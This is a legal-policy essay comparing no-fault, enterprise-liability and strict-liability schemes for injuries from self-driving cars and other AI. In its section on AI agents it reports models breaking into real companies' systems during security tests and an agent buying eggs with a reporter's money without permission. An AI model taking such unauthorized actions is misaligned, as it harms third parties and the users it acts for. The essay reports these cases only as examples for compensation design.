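Abraham and Rabin rejected first-party insurance for highly automated vehicles because the owner has no control over how the car drives. Higher premiums for owners could improve safety only if buyers compared insurance quotes before choosing a car, and manufacturers then worked out how many sales they had lost to high premiums and redesigned their vehicles. It is simpler to charge the manufacturer, which already decides how much to spend on avoiding crashes. A manufacturer that pays for crashes that cannot yet be avoided also has a reason to look for ways to prevent them.

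Abraham and Rabin modeled manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) on workers' compensation, with the manufacturer in the employer's place. As in Keeton and O'Connell's 1965 plan, victims give up tort rights in exchange for assured payment, but the manufacturer pays instead of the motorist's insurer. Victims also give up more under MER, because the 1965 plan let people with large losses sue for the excess. In its scheduled payments and administrative judges, MER more closely resembles the Columbia Plan of 1932.

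Manufacturers' incentive to improve safety depends on how the fund divides its costs. At first, each manufacturer would pay according to its market share. Suppose two companies each sell half of all HAVs and the fund pays out $100 million, $80 million of it for crashes involving the first company's cars. Each company would pay $50 million, so the safer one would subsidize the other. Once there was enough data, the fund would switch to experience rating and charge the first company $80 million and the second $20 million. Until then, manufacturers would lack most of the safety incentive that justifies charging them.

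### Crashes between automated and conventional vehicles

MER is simplest when a collision involves no conventional vehicle, but few collisions would be like that when the law took effect. If HAVs were 25% of vehicles and cars collided at random, about 6% of two-car crashes would involve two HAVs and 38% would involve one. So in six out of seven two-car crashes involving an HAV, the other car would be conventional. If HAVs were better at avoiding crashes, that proportion would be higher.

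Abraham and Rabin set out three ways to treat people hurt in a conventional vehicle when it collides with an automated one, without firmly choosing one. The law could let them keep their right to sue in tort, which would preserve the lawsuits over software that manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) is meant to end. It could give them MER benefits instead, which would give manufacturers a reason to build cars that avoid bad human drivers. Or it could make owners of conventional vehicles buy first-party insurance with the same benefits, which would spare buyers of automated vehicles the cost but remove that incentive for manufacturers. Some owners would also not buy the insurance, just as 13% of drivers lacked compulsory liability insurance in 2015.

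Giving occupants of conventional vehicles access to manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) fits the rest of the plan best. The main objection is that manufacturers would have to pay drunk and distracted drivers who hit their highly automated vehicles (HAVs). Abraham and Rabin suggested excluding drivers whose negligence was egregious when the HAV had played little part, such as a drunk driver who rams a nearly stopped HAV. They also suggested a temporary tax credit for HAV buyers, because the purchase price would include the cost of injuries to people in other cars.

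Abraham and Rabin also preferred to abolish tort claims by occupants of highly automated vehicles against careless drivers of conventional vehicles. If that proved politically impossible, the occupants could sue the driver for losses that Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) had not covered.

### Rival proposals

Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, would keep product liability law and give manufacturers a clear way to satisfy it. A manufacturer would not be liable for design defects if testing before sale showed that its vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it had warned buyers of the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin thought this standard far too easy to meet, because forecasts suggested that HAVs would cut crashes by 80 to 90%. They pointed out that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

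Abraham and Rabin were right that Geistfeld's standard would be easy to meet. The robotaxi company Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the cars were still in roughly 185 crashes in which somebody was hurt. Geistfeld's standard would rule out most design claims by those victims. MER would pay the passengers, pedestrians and cyclists among them, and perhaps people in other cars too.

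The two proposals need not compete, however, because Geistfeld meant his standard for the transition to automated driving, and MER would begin only when that transition was well under way.

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, went further than Geistfeld. As Abraham and Rabin describe the essay, he would make the vehicle's manufacturer and the makers of its parts strictly liable together, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them without proving a defect. He worried that nobody could tell whose component had caused a crash. Abraham and Rabin answered that manufacturers could settle this in advance by contract with their suppliers. Vladeck also rejected no-fault, though with some hesitation, because the state laws had not reduced insurance costs. Those laws charged motorists, so their record is weak evidence about a levy on manufacturers, though it is a fair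 warning about medical bills.

In a 2019 article for the Cato Institute, Kyle Logue proposes applying manufacturer liability to every new car, including those that people drive. This addresses a weakness in MER, which would put the full cost of an HAV's crashes into its price while health insurers and taxpayers kept paying much of the cost of human driving. Suppose crashes cost $6,000 over the life of a human-driven car and $1,000 over the life of an HAV. MER would add $1,000 to the HAV's price and nothing to the human-driven car's. Logue's scheme would also add $6,000 to the human-driven car's price, giving the HAV a $5,000 price advantage.

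Manufacturers can't control human drivers, so Logue hoped that they would work with insurers that monitor driving and set premiums accordingly, or lease cars and take them back from bad drivers. He left open how long a manufacturer would remain liable for an old car and how poorer families would afford a new one. His scheme would cover property damage but probably not pain and suffering. The evidence that no-fault laws may have raised traffic deaths is also a reason to be more careful about extending no-fault to human drivers than to HAVs, because a human driver may take less care when someone else is paying, while an HAV's occupants aren't driving.

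Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) extended the idea to all physical injuries from AI systems, including medical AI and robots. He proposed a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, this time with scheduled payments for noneconomic loss. He excluded AI that gives financial advice, because a market crash hurts everyone at once and no company could insure its customers against it.

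Ellen Bublick, who reviewed a draft of Abraham and Rabin's article for Jotwell in 2018, asked when a crash should be attributed to the vehicle. Snow, bad road design or a failure in another car's communications could each contribute. She also noted that MER closely resembled older theories of enterprise liability, which hold that a business should bear the cost of the accidents it produces, and said that scholars would have to defend those theories more generally.

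Manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) mostly settles whether a victim is compensated. A passenger hurt when a highly automated vehicle slides on ice collects because the injury arose from the vehicle's operation. But under experience rating, a company that sells many cars in Minnesota would pay more than one that sells in Arizona, even if their software were equally good. The fund would have to adjust levies for weather and roads, and the plan doesn't include a method for doing so.

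### The plan's assumptions in late 2026

The 25% threshold is still a long way off. Waymo notes that Americans drive trillions of miles a year, so all of its driverless miles to date equal about one ten-thousandth of one year's traffic. Abraham and Rabin cited forecasts ranging from complete adoption by about 2033 to only 24.8% adoption by 2045. Under the slower forecast, MER would not begin for almost another twenty years.

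The share of registered vehicles may also be the wrong test. If each HAV were a robotaxi that drove five times as far as a private car, HAVs would account for more than 60% of all miles by the time they made up 25% of vehicles. Fleets also complicate the question of who pays. Waymo is testing its driving system in Hyundai's Ioniq 5, and under a levy on vehicle manufacturers, Hyundai would pay for how Waymo's software drives. Contracts could shift the cost, as Abraham and Rabin expected with parts suppliers, but charging the company that supplies the driving system would be simpler.

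The safety forecast has held up better. Waymo's results through June 2026 fall within the predicted 80 to 90% reduction in crashes, although Quartz (2026) notes that the company's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and the cities in the data get little snow. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how often local human drivers crash. In data through March, Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranged only from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles across five cities, while the human rate ranged from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, so many claims would depend on how the plan treats mixed crashes, which Abraham and Rabin left open.

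The best-known recent verdict on automated driving involved a car that Abraham and Rabin's plan would not cover. The car, a Tesla Model S, was running on Autopilot, which required constant supervision by the driver, so it was a conventional vehicle in their terms. In April 2019, George McGee was driving it in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

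In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, about $128 million.

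The verdict shows that a jury can decide a defect case about automated driving, but this jury was asked whether Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had encouraged a driver to stop paying attention. Jurors know something about distracted drivers. At Level 4 there is no driver to distract, so jurors would have to judge the software itself. The case does support the complaint about delay, since the parties were still in court more than seven years after the crash.

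It also shows how much less some families would receive under MER. Had the car been an HAV covered by MER, Benavides's heirs would have received at most $1 million for her death, compared with the $19.5 million awarded to her estate. They could still have sought punitive damages if state law allowed them, so MER might not have prevented the punitive award, which was the largest part of the verdict.

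Abraham and Rabin argued that manufacturers would have at least as much reason to build safe cars as they do under tort law, because they would pay for every injury, not only those caused by a proven defect. Whether this holds for deaths depends on how often families now win large awards. If more than about one death in twenty led to an award of $19.5 million, a fund paying $1 million per death would cost manufacturers less than tort does, leaving aside punitive damages and legal costs.

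## British automated-vehicle law and proposed funds for other AI harms

Logue's 2026 plan to cover physical injuries from AI would extend no-fault insurance to a new kind of injury, as O'Connell tried to do some fifty years earlier. After the first states passed no-fault laws, O'Connell wanted to cover people hurt by products and medical treatment too. He needed a different design because it was much harder to say which of these injuries the insurance should pay for.

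### O'Connell's attempts to go beyond cars

Malpractice insurance was more wasteful than car insurance. According to O'Connell's *Harnessing the Liability Lottery* (1979), only 28 cents of each dollar spent on malpractice insurance reached an injured patient. Keeton's figures imply about 45 cents for car insurance. The average product-injury claim took 19 months to close, and larger claims took much longer.

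Car crashes are easy to insure because everyone can see that one happened, and a statute can say in one sentence which policy pays. Medical injuries are harder to insure. If a patient dies a week after surgery, the cause may be the disease, an ordinary risk of the operation, or a surgeon's mistake. An insurer that owes money for every death caused by treatment has to decide which it was, and that can take as long as deciding who was at fault. Products raise the same difficulty. Someone who cuts a thumb while slicing onions has been injured by a knife, but hardly anyone would expect the knife's maker to pay.

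The law professor Schwartz (1975), in *Professor O'Connell's Method for Ending Insult to Injury*, added a practical reason why the car plan didn't transfer to other kinds of accidents. Most motorists already had liability insurance, which legislators could convert into no-fault cover, while airline passengers, for example, had nothing comparable. O'Connell also rejected requiring every business to pay for all the injuries it causes, because of the cost and the disputes over causation.

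O'Connell proposed "elective no-fault", which would let each business define the insured event. A company would choose some of the risks it typically creates and promise to pay victims' out-of-pocket losses from them. It would pay nothing for pain and suffering or for losses that other insurance covered. In exchange, victims could not sue the company over those injuries, up to the limit it had chosen. A company could try the arrangement in one region first, or limit it to a product's early years on the market.

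Schwartz thought the plan might suit airlines, since a crash is easy to define, but he doubted that companies should have so much power over the terms. A grossly negligent airline would keep its protection from lawsuits. Victims' health insurance would also pay part of the cost of its accidents. If an airline chose a limit of $200,000, a victim with a $225,000 claim would have to find a lawyer willing to fight an air-crash case for the last $25,000.

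By 1979 O'Connell had reversed the plan, so that the potential victim would buy the insurance and sign over any future tort claim to the insurer. Suppose a customer with $10,000 of cover suffers $8,000 of economic loss and $12,000 of pain and suffering. The insurer promptly pays the $8,000 and takes over the whole $20,000 claim. If it wins, it uses the other $12,000 to pay customers who have nobody to sue. Customers would have to sign before any injury, because someone who already had a strong claim would keep it.

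### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

British law on self-driving cars also has an insurer pay the victim and then pursue whoever was responsible, but the victim gives up nothing. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable when an insured car wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. A car is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so Autopilot in the Florida case would not have qualified.

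The insurer owes ordinary tort damages, including money for pain and suffering, to pedestrians, passengers and people in other vehicles. It owes the same damages to the person in the driver's seat, whom ordinary liability insurance would not cover. It also pays for damage to other people's property, up to the limit for compulsory motor insurance, but not for damage to the car itself.

The Act has a few exceptions:

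- A victim's own carelessness reduces the payment, as it would in a negligence case.
- The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.
- A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if they resulted from software changes that the policy prohibits, or from a failure to install updates that the person knew, or should have known, were critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it may be able to recover the money from the insured person.

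Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who stepped out without looking. Full damages would be £200,000, but the pedestrian was 25% to blame, so the insurer pays £150,000. The insurer can then claim that amount from anyone who would have been liable to the pedestrian, such as a manufacturer whose software was defective. Abraham and Rabin's fund might have paid nothing to someone who stepped directly in front of the car.

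The dispute over software therefore still happens, but between two companies and after the victim has been paid. This helps the victim but does less for safety, because an insurer that cannot prove a defect has to bear the cost and pass it on to car owners in premiums. That is why Abraham and Rabin wanted manufacturers to pay. The victim also still has to show that the car helped cause the accident, which could be difficult for a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked properly.

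The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's duty to pay but changes which vehicles it covers. The 2018 Act relied on a list kept by the transport secretary, and no vehicle was on it when Parliament passed the new law. The 2024 Act replaces the list with an authorisation system, in which a company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. That company would be an obvious target for an insurer trying to recover its money. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. There are therefore almost no past claims by which to judge the insurer's duty to pay.

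### The American vaccine program

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has a much longer record. Abraham's co-author Rabin recounts in *The Renaissance of Accident Law Plans Revisited* (2005) that Congress created it in 1986, after six manufacturers had stopped making vaccines for fear of lawsuits. A tax of 75 cents on each dose funds the program, according to Jotwell's *Unpacking The Shortcomings Of The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2017). The tax is the same whether a vaccine causes many injuries or few, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines.

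Congress dealt with O'Connell's problem of the insured event by creating a table that lists certain injuries for each vaccine and the period within which they must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family has to prove causation. A special master, who is a kind of judge, decides the claim. The program pays for medical care, rehabilitation and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

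Families must apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer. They may then reject its decision and go to court, but their claims are weaker than those of other injured people. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Even before that ruling, Rabin thought the program had effectively eliminated tort claims over vaccine injuries.

Claimants in the program no longer had to prove fault, but the parties could still dispute causation and what each child needed. Stanford News (2015) reported Engstrom's finding that the average case took more than five years, longer than similar claims in court. In one case, government lawyers contested whether a severely disabled 14-year-old girl was entitled to a $40 pair of high-top shoes.

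*"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015), from the vaccine-advocacy site Shot of Prevention, disagreed with Engstrom's criticisms. It pointed out that Congress also wanted to keep manufacturers in the market, and argued that the program was substantially easier on claimants than a lawsuit. The first point is fair, since a program can protect the vaccine supply even if it pays families slowly. The second is compatible with Engstrom's figures, because a slow claim may still be easier to win.

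Claims can still end up in tort when a no-fault fund exists, as happened with two state funds for babies with birth-related brain injuries. Florida and Virginia set them up after malpractice insurers raised premiums or stopped covering obstetricians, and participating doctors and hospitals pay flat annual fees. A 1997 study that Rabin cites found that about half of the Florida families it examined had started with a lawsuit, compared with about 14% in Virginia. Florida's courts had interpreted the law to leave many lawsuits open, while Virginia's restriction was much stricter. The share of claims that end up in tort therefore seems to depend heavily on how strictly legislators and judges limit lawsuits, and the designers of a fund for AI harms would face the same choice.

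### Two proposals for AI funds

In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), Ha-Chi Tran, then an independent researcher, used vaccine programs as the model for an AI fund. The paper starts from regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets selected companies test new products under supervision and temporarily relaxes some rules. Companies usually remain liable for harm to outsiders, but the exemptions may make a fault-based claim harder to bring, and a victim may be unable to show which part of an AI system went wrong.

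Tran would have the state pay these victims without proof of negligence or a defect. Tran mainly argues that a government that designs and supervises an experiment has helped create the risk. A fund would also spare small companies, especially in poorer countries, from liabilities they could not afford. Tran left open whether victims could still sue and how the state and industry would share the cost.

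The sandbox makes the insured event somewhat easier to define, since the regulator knows which companies are taking part and when. Victims would still have to show that the AI system harmed them, and Tran's proposal has no equivalent of the vaccine table. The financing also differs, since the American program relies on a vaccine tax instead of general public money. Tran later questioned, in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), whether governments should underwrite private AI risks at all when the technology doesn't clearly produce a public good, as vaccination does. That doubt applies to much of what companies would test in a sandbox.

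*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on AI agents from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers a wider range of harms. It compares tort liability (the stick), immunity in exchange for safety measures such as audits (the carrot) and no-fault compensation (the net). AI agents are systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision, and many of their mistakes cost money without injuring anyone. In one of the report's examples, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission.

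To claim from the fund, a victim would have to show only that the harm occurred and that it fell into a listed category, such as an unauthorized transaction or disruption to a business. Haykel saw several obstacles. Nobody has enough claims data to set contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others, and members may spend less on safety because the fund pays for their failures. Haykel suggested starting with a pilot for financial agents that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount.

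### Applying the funds to the 2026 intrusions

In 2026 AI agents caused a kind of harm that few of these schemes had addressed. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents involving their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

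Suppose an intrusion of this kind costs a company $150,000 for investigators and $400,000 in sales lost while its systems are offline, but injures nobody and damages no equipment. The British Act, the vaccine program, Abraham and Rabin's fund and Logue's AI statute would pay nothing. Tran's fund would pay only if the test had taken place in a regulatory sandbox, and perhaps not even then, because Tran did not say whether purely financial loss would count. Only Haykel's category of business disruption clearly covers these losses.

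Under the simplest trigger, the fund would pay whenever a developer's records showed that its agent had entered another company's systems without permission. Nobody would need to decide whether the configuration error was careless. This works when the developer admits what happened, but a company that discovers an unexplained intrusion often cannot tell who or what was responsible. Criminals also use AI agents, so a fund that paid for every intrusion involving one would amount to general insurance against cybercrime. Limiting the fund to agents under the developer's own control would avoid that, but victims would then depend on developers to keep good records and report incidents honestly.

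If the responsible developer is known, it could pay the whole $550,000. A levy on all developers would make careful ones help pay, like the flat tax on vaccines. Pooling helps mainly when the responsible developer is unknown, bankrupt or refuses to pay. Haykel points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when those responsible for a spill cannot or will not pay, and then tries to recover the money from them.

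Purely financial loss is the hardest to cover. British and American courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases unless the parties had a special relationship, although a victim may have other claims, for example under computer-misuse laws. So the company in this example has only a weak tort claim to give up. Keeton and O'Connell's bargain depended on victims having claims worth trading, and vaccine makers accepted a tax because it freed them from lawsuits they feared. AI developers would gain much less from a fund for losses that courts often wouldn't make them pay.

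The losses could also occur all at once, which is why Logue excluded AI that gives financial advice. If an agent disrupted a software supplier with 10,000 business customers and each lost $50,000, a single incident would cost $500 million. A fund would probably have to cap total payments per incident, or cover the cost of investigation and repair but not lost sales.

### The case for leaving the law alone

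The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group of English lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, thinks courts can handle most AI harms without a new system. It published its legal statement on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers harms that nobody caused deliberately.

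SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarizes the UKJT's reasoning. Contracts will settle most disputes between businesses that deal with each other. Where there is no contract, negligence will be the main basis for claims, and careless users of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of general-purpose models will face less risk of liability when someone else uses a model in an unforeseeable way. Liability without fault generally applies only when the AI is part of a tangible product, so it covers self-driving cars but not most standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

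The statement does not bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. When the draft appeared, the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that the Taskforce explains the law as it stands and takes no position on reform. Courts may well be able to decide AI cases under existing rules, but it is unclear how many victims could afford to bring them. Keeton and O'Connell raised the same concern about car crashes. Parliament had already decided that existing rules were not good enough for people hurt by self-driving cars.

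The Taskforce's approach suits the agent intrusions fairly well in one respect, because the developers were running the tests themselves and could hardly blame an unforeseeable user. But the usual bar on recovering compensation for purely financial loss would still apply.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would make AI developers pay for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known argument for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Like a car manufacturer under Abraham and Rabin's levy, a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think to ask about.

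Weil was most worried about disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Damages awarded after such a disaster could not deter the developer, so he proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. An intrusion that cost $550,000 but might have shut down a hospital could be such a case. A fund that pays fixed benefits from a shared levy cannot deter developers in this way unless it charges each one for near misses as well as losses.

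Strict liability also makes each developer pay for its own accidents from the start. Experience rating needs a claims history first, so this is an advantage while so little data exists. But victims still have to sue and prove causation, and nobody will do that over a loss as small as a carton of eggs. The traditional American rule of strict liability for unusually dangerous activities covers harm to people and their property, so it might not help a company that had only lost money.

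Congress could settle that question by statute. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The companies whose systems the agents entered were third parties because they had never agreed to take part in a test. The draft had not become law as of early December 2026.

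Strict liability and a compensation fund can also work together. The oil spill fund can recover its money because American law makes those responsible for a spill strictly liable for cleanup costs and damage. An AI fund that paid first would need a similar rule. Without one, it would have to prove negligence or a defect to get its money back, and if it couldn't, whoever financed the fund would bear the cost.
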